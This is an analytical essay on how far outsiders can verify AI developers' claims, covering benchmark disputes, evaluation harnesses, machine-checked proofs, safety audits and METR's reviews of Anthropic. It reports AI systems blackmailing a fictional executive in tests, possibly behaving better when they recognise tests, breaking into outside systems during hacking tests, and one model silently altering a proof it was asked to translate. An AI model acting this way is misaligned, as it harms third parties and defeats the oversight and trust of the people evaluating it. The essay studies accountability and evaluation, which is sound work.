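None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Six of the eight developers' scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but six or more would be higher about 14% of the time if gaps were equally likely in either direction. Mistral's score came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Without it, six of seven scores are higher, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the average gap is 1.1 points. This is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher, which could happen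 innocently because developers know best which instructions suit their models.

The comparison could not reliably detect small exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of roughly 2 to 3 points, so a gap generally had to exceed 4 to 6 points to count as significant. If a developer had added 3 points to a model's true score and the standard error was also 3 points, the comparison would have detected this only about 17% of the time.

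It also covers only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which is so short and popular that a developer who invented a score could expect someone to find out within weeks. The opportunist in Sobel's model is honest when it gives up little by being honest, and waits to lie until it can gain more. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence that large developers do not make up scores on well-known public tests, but much weaker evidence about claims that are harder to check.

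### Three earlier disputes

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small American start-up, announced a model called Reflection 70B, calling it the best open model in the world. Because the model was open, anyone could download and test it, and within days outsiders reported that it did no better than the Meta model it was based on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered testers a version running on private servers. Some users alleged that this version was secretly passing their questions to a rival's model, which Shumer's partner in the project denied. He also later acknowledged that a bug in his testing code had inflated some of the original scores.

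The second dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned. OpenAI paid for the set and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25% on the set. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them.

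In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3, which scored about 10%. It noted that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the problem set and might have used a better harness or more computing power. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that runs other AI benchmarks, said that the released model was not the one it had tested in December. The gap does not establish that OpenAI's December figure was false, but for four months the only score outsiders had seen was one that buyers could not get from the product they were eventually offered. Epoch AI had published a result that embarrassed a company that had funded it, which is some reason to trust its GPQA comparison.

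Meta's case involved Chatbot Arena, a website run by an organisation then called LMArena. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place in the ranking. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement used that label, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

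*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before Llama 4 came out. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would be about two standard errors above the true one by luck alone. More votes after release would gradually remove that luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that visitors liked best. Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, so the companies that received the most votes and questions had another advantage. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

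In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His claim remains an allegation, though he was well placed to know. Meta had earlier denied a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

Yet Llama 4's GPQA score held up reasonably well. Its 2.8-point gap was the largest upward gap in Epoch AI's table, but it was well within the margin of error. Anyone who dismissed all of Meta's numbers as worthless after the Arena dispute would have been wrong about this one. Suspicion should extend to claims that share the cause of the first failure. Entering a specially tuned version could distort any score that outsiders couldn't reproduce with the released model, so it would have been reasonable to doubt those scores,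 but not Epoch AI's own run of the released model. For the same reason, the GPQA result doesn't clear Meta over the Arena entry.

The three disputes also took very different amounts of time to emerge. Problems with Reflection 70B and Llama 4 appeared within days because anyone could download the models, but outsiders could not test o3 until OpenAI released it.

### Which tests developers choose

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, featured in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two companies' models will therefore often find few scores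 in common.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did the same. Others called it a test of reasoning, or of how well a model acts as an agent. Developers wholly or partly created a further 36 benchmarks that they then used to promote their own models.

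One would expect this pattern if companies picked tests to flatter their models, but also, roughly, if new abilities required new tests. Baack and colleagues recorded only what developers highlighted, so they cannot tell which results the companies had but left out. They also excluded the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, some of which report less flattering scores. Their figures show how hard it is to compare models from announcements, but not how often the choice of tests amounts to misrepresentation.

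Known faults in a test do not seem to deter developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported on its review of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert questions. It found that about 29% of those it reviewed had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the report.

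OpenAI dropped a popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after checking it. The benchmark has 500 real software problems. The model has to change a program's code, and automatic tests then determine whether the change works. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024, and in February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models.

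Each of these faults makes the other worse. A test that accepts only the original programmers' exact solution will fail a capable model that solves the problem differently and pass a model that has memorized the original. The 82 problems make up 16% of the set, so the difference between two models that both score above 80% may largely reflect memorization. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but a new set helps only until its problems also appear in training data.

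### Two scores for one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured the 99.9% itself and also measured a score of 62.7%.

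The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness treats every company's model alike. With it, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning from earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it, so Astra's reasoning carries over from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the system condenses it instead of cutting off the oldest part.

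| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that its older GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on the public version of the games with the official Standard harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but it uses the same settings in its own products and had publicly criticized the Standard harness before it had Astra to promote.

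Both of Astra's scores are true. A customer who plans to use it with OpenAI's memory features should look at the second column, and someone comparing developers should look at the first. Comparing a number from one column with a number from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

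Some people also treated the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can learn whatever a person can. ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a major milestone but does not call it proof of AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. An independent check of a score therefore does not verify the conclusions that the developer or anyone else draws from it.

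### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

Outsiders can't rerun a test on an unreleased model, but they may be able to check what it produced. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only some came with proofs that a computer could check.

The computer-checked proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program rejects the proof unless every step follows from the ones before. Lean's false-pass rate is therefore very low and hardly depends on the firm's honesty. Even if the check approved one false claim in a thousand, a pass would raise belief in a known opportunist's claim from the 60% base rate in the Tarnwell example to over 99.9%.

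People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the firm claims to have proved. The most thorough example so far comes from another company. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with the company's Claude model, and the proof ran to 17 million lines. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it after checking four things:

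- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- The code runs without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools confirmed the match.
- The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

None of this required thinking well of Anthropic or even understanding the proof, which Alpöge himself says he has not fully mastered. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, that proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Outsiders therefore had much less reason to be sure of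 it than of the other proof.

A Lean proof verifies a narrower claim than people may assume. In September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presented an earlier solution by one of its models as both a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. For example, one estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean result is weaker.

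They illustrate the problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed Lean's check. The theorem was true, but a reader who thought the check had confirmed the written proof would have been misled.

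Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The paper still needs human reviewers, like any other.

Lean also cannot confirm how a proof came about. OpenAI's larger claim is about what its model can do, and judging that claim requires knowing how much people helped, how many problems the model failed to solve and whether it used someone else's ideas. When the company published ten earlier results in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI disclosed more in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the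 company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family of results answers one of them, the success rate was about 9%. But this rate relies on OpenAI's own figures, and the company has not published the list of failures that some mathematicians have asked for.

Buckmaster and Alpöge have accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI denies the allegation, and a proof checker cannot settle it.

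### The manuscripts without a machine check

Within a day of publishing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the company's own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Who found it matters for OpenAI's credibility, because an admission counts for more when nobody else was about to expose the error.

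Seventeen corrections in 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found in the first days. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to rely on OpenAI or check the mathematics themselves, which few can do. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

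OpenAI said from the start that results without a Lean proof might be wrong. This warning makes the three withdrawals look more like honest errors than misrepresentation. But the lack of a Lean proof may count more against a result as time passes. If OpenAI's models can easily turn most correct proofs into Lean, the results that still lack a Lean proof a year from now will increasingly be those where an attempt to produce one failed.

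Outsiders can also have to trust a claim at first and be able to verify it later. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces. It initially published nothing else, so outsiders had only its word. OpenAI had convened five outside physicists to examine the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the theorem in the Lean code matched the problem. They also published the code, which is about a million lines long, so other people no longer have to trust them or OpenAI on whether the theorem holds. The 1,147-page written proof was still secret then, and the physicists said they did not fully understand it.

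### Do outsiders discount a disputed record?

Nobody seems to have directly tested how a company's reputation affects trust in its technical claims. In a good experiment, researchers would show experts the same result under different companies' names and ask how likely it was to be right. The evidence so far is indirect, and most of it comes from reactions to OpenAI's mathematical claims.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing papers that solved them, which the person who kept the list of problems had missed. The researchers involved admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Mathematicians still took the company's Navier–Stokes claim seriously eleven months later. According to Hindustan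 Times, they knew the proof was worth studying because it came with Lean code. We would expect this if a check can replace trust, but we don't know how they would have viewed the claim without the code.

Many mathematicians are angry with OpenAI. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 signed a statement criticising the rush to announce the Navier–Stokes result and the lack of credit for earlier work, and one association has urged colleagues to stop working with the company. These objections concern OpenAI's conduct, and someone can hold them while accepting that its theorems are correct. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first, but the reason he gave was mathematicians' scepticism about AI in general.

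Journalists seem to have discounted OpenAI's claims very little. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Only five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its explanation of how much the harness mattered.

A large company's name may even help a weak manuscript get read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October texts as AI slop. He told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

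## Checking claims about AI safety

Outsiders can rarely check AI safety claims as directly as they can run a proof checker on published code or, if they can afford it, repeat a benchmark on a released model. When an AI company says that its newest model is unlikely to sabotage the work it is given, most of the evidence is in test records and monitoring logs that only the company's staff can see. Some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as how close a model came to helping someone make a biological weapon, and some would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a safety test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

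The people at risk may also be neither customers nor investors, and a firm's share price falls very little in response to harm it does to third parties. A company that exaggerates how well its model resists misuse by criminals may therefore receive no complaints until something goes wrong.

Most safety claims require showing that something will not happen, which is harder than showing that a model can do something. Solving a problem once is enough to prove that a model can solve it. But a model that behaves well in 1,000 tests could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times a day if it had a million conversations daily.

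### Four kinds of safety claim

Among safety claims, test results are the most like capability scores. In a study published in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test, but warned that they might have known about the test beforehand. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody at the AI company intended it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

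Companies also claim that particular safeguards are in place, and such a claim can be false without anyone lying. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Claude models also broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly. Anthropic has admitted both errors, but an outsider with access to the running systems could have caught either one easily by sending a forbidden request or trying to load a web page.

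Overall judgements, such as "catastrophic risk is low", are much harder to check because they combine many test results with assumptions and expert opinion. A reviewer may accept the conclusion and still reject the argument for it. In May 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February statements about the risks of automating AI research and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). For example, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how its models were used provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing.

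The fourth kind is a commitment about what the company will do. Nobody can verify a commitment when the company makes it, but outsiders can record which ones it keeps.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

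According to Tom's Hardware, the company said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would only change which company was ahead.

Critics see the change as part of a pattern. Nathan Calvin, who had objected to Anthropic's proposals for AI legislation, included it in a list of decisions that made him ask what sort of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model.

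Openly dropping a promise is not misrepresentation unless the company never meant to keep it. But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing means losing ground to competitors, and that pressure was foreseeable in 2023. Outsiders should therefore put less weight on Anthropic's other promises that competition could make hard to keep. They have much less reason to doubt its test results. They should also count the promises it has kept. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and by mid-October six were doing so, though that commitment was far easier to keep than a promise to pause.

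The replacement also depends on verification. If each company will stop only when its rivals have stopped, each needs a reliable way to check whether they have.

### How deep an audit goes

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 range from fixed-length audits of particular systems to continuous verification.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
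| 1 | Mostly information from the company about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the suggested minimum for frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word, with attention to risks across the company | The suggested near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
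| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, an auditor might need to see inside the model, read records of its training and of management decisions, and interview staff. Records of how the company uses its computing power show why wider access helps. If a company owns enough chips for ten large training runs but reports only seven, the auditor can ask how it used the remaining capacity.

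Audits at levels 1 and 2 can find plenty of errors, but they are mainly useful against honest mistakes. If someone forgot to switch on a classifier, the records the company hands over will probably show it, because nobody has tried to remove the evidence. A company that wanted to deceive the auditor could leave out that record or supply a different model. Catching deliberate deception takes something like levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible, so no current audit can rule out deception by a determined company.

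Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding, because a change to a model can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR and other evaluators, which would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine their case for more auditing carefully, but their criticism of current auditing practice does little to promote that practice.

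### Should a firm's record set its level?

In the filter example, a claim that passed a test opportunists could game had a 4% chance of being false if the firm had a clean record, and a 30% chance if the firm was a known opportunist. With a test that nobody could game, these chances fell to 1% and 7%. The better test lowered the chance of a false claim about seven times as much for the opportunist as for the firm with the clean record. If thorough audits are scarce, this is a reason to use them on firms that have deceived people before, as in Harrington's watch list for polluters.

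But a firm's record is a poor guide to how much harm its next false claim could do. Suppose a false claim from the clean firm would do a hundred times as much damage as one from the opportunist, because the clean firm has the more dangerous model. The better test is then worth more than ten times as much at the clean firm. New companies have no record, and a clean record is least reassuring when the stakes are highest, because an opportunist like the one in Sobel's model behaves well until the gain from lying is large enough.

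It would make more sense to set a minimum level of verification for every company based on the harm a false claim could do. The level would rise for any company that has admitted deceiving a verifier, or that a court or agency has found to have done so. Neither a clean record nor an unproven allegation would change the level. The higher level should end once the company meets published conditions, since a company that can't escape suspicion has little reason to improve. For now, the rule could raise a company only from level 1 to level 2, so buyers and regulators would need other protection against a company proven to have deceived a verifier, such as limits on what they let its models do.

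### METR's three sets of terms

In autumn 2026, METR worked on Anthropic's safety claims under three arrangements. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November | Embedded access, announced 15 October |
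|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general |
| METR's evidence | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Internal systems, with access close to that of risk-assessment staff |
| METR's effort | Three authors, "relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people with company laptops and office space |
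| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information | No veto, and narrowly defined redactions that METR can dispute in public |

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change before publication. Anthropic had the most control over this review and barely used it, probably because a short review of a risk report contained little that would help a competitor.

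A company's power to veto a review can matter even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who expects a veto may soften a criticism. If the company does block unfavourable reviews, outsiders see only the favourable ones, just as Tarnwell's customers would see only the one passing result out of six. Neither necessarily happened here, but readers can't tell from one published review how many others the company would have allowed.

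METR had much deeper access for the November assessment. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, training data and staff surveys, and two of its best-informed researchers met METR's team frequently. In return, Anthropic got the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

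The embedded arrangement, which gives an outside evaluator nearly the same access as the company's own staff, is in principle the most promising of the three. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

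Anthropic says the November assessment was separate from the embedded programme. It says it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions customer data, privileged information and model design as categories Anthropic can redact under the new terms. Much of what Anthropic removed in November may not fit any of these categories, so the first embedded report on a similar subject will be a good test of how narrow they are.

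### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup could cause dangerous abilities to appear sooner than safeguards for them. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

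The public part of the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, adapted from one that Epoch AI designed. METR calculated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

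Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR offered for the difference: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the early scores were too low, the later improvement would look faster than it was.

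METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase its training computing power faster. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if employees write code 12 times faster, their research may not speed up as much, because they may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

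Outsiders can repeat little of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that the released models' scores alone could have fit a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Only Anthropic has the unreleased models. METR saw their scores but didn't ask to run the models, so it was also trusting the company on this point. On the scale of assurance levels, the assessment was probably closer to level 2 than level 3, because the access was deep but the records came from the company.

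### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company said it had become less confident of this because its best task-based tests could no longer measure further improvement, according to Benzinga (2026).

METR read the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

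The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. It could still mislead, because a reader would probably not guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company's own estimate was so close to 2. Calling the sentence selective is an inference, and the company can reply that it believed the true figure was lower and had said it was unsure. METR's October estimate does not settle the matter either, because it compares recent progress with earlier progress, while the August claim compared research with AI to the same research without it.

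In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

It is unclear whether Anthropic stood to gain more from a lower figure or a higher one. A lower figure kept the company further from the threshold, but it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. Someone who assumed that firms always exaggerate to seem more impressive would have misjudged this claim.

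### Were the redactions justified?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

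This argument is plausible, since a rival could copy a training method that METR had identified as the main cause. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was that sensitive, and Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR passed on the company's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Readers therefore had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR gains much less from a reassuring answer, but readers still cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

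There are options between publishing a safety assessment in full and publishing almost none of it. Someone who is neither a competitor nor a member of the public could read METR's full assessment, which was about 100 pages long. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. thezvi would like Congress to demand the full METR assessment. Another evaluator could also read it and say whether they reached the same conclusion, so that readers no longer had to depend on one team's judgement. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Readers could compare that analysis with METR's figures, but it would still come from the company.

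This problem was less acute in most of METR's earlier work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions. Redactions evidently became more of an obstacle when the question was how a company makes progress.

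### Outside review of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it has admitted responsibility. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports the same day. METR describes its report as a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

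Evidence about the break-in itself was easier to trust than most evidence about safety, because the victim had its own records and had gone public before OpenAI identified the attacker. OpenAI could not have hidden the attack by editing its own logs. But outsiders presumably needed OpenAI to supply the records of the agents' reasoning and collaboration. When an incident never leaves a company's own computers, there is no victim with separate records.

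OpenAI has also promised to host embedded evaluators like Anthropic's. The value of that promise will depend on the terms. Reuters reported in October that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. The voluntary White House accord that both companies signed also calls for outside evaluation.

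Governments could check safety claims without depending on a company's goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own tests. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has stopped publishing. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from this silence, which could mean that the models did well, that they did badly or that officials have decided to keep all results private.

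### Can a small, invited team check a large company?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

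A small team's chance of finding a problem depends on how many records reveal it. If 1% of a company's safety records reveal a problem, a team that reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. If a single record out of 100,000 reveals it, the chance is 0.3%. A small team can therefore judge whether a company is generally careless, but it will probably miss a hidden problem that few records reveal, unless an employee tells it where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, which may help more than adding several evaluators.

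The second objection is that the companies choose their evaluators. The Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable auditors can become when the firms they check choose and pay them. METR does not take payment, which removes part of the problem, but it needs access to do its work, and Anthropic can decide whom to invite next. So far METR has acted independently. It criticised the company's February argument, and in November it said the public had been given the impression that the speed-up was smaller than it was. Both findings are evidence of independence because they could have put METR's future access at risk. They are weaker evidence of how the next evaluator will behave, since it may depend more on being invited.

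Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and that people wait before leaving a developer for a job at its auditor, or the reverse. Having someone other than the company assign the evaluator would deal with the problem more directly.

Former employees are another source of evidence that companies do not choose. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. This allegation about the industry's conduct does not establish that any particular statement in the reports was false, but he would know better than most outsiders which statements deserve a closer look.

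### Do companies that disclose incidents pay for it?

Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff noticed transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in among them. Preparing for an outside check had exposed the error before METR read anything. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic says it found no other case as serious. That claim still depends on the company's own search, carried out partly by its own model.

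Holding these disclosures against Anthropic is a problem because a company that searches harder finds more incidents. Suppose one company has four incidents and finds them all, while another has twenty and searches a tenth of its records. The second will probably report about two. Ranking the companies by reported incidents would then favor the more dangerous one, and both companies will learn to search less.

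A report of a break-in is therefore evidence that the company's safeguards are weaker than it had thought, but also that the company reports bad news, which makes its other reports more believable. The commentator behind thezvi similarly found some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming but, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought moderately better of the company for them, assuming it was not hiding anything worse.

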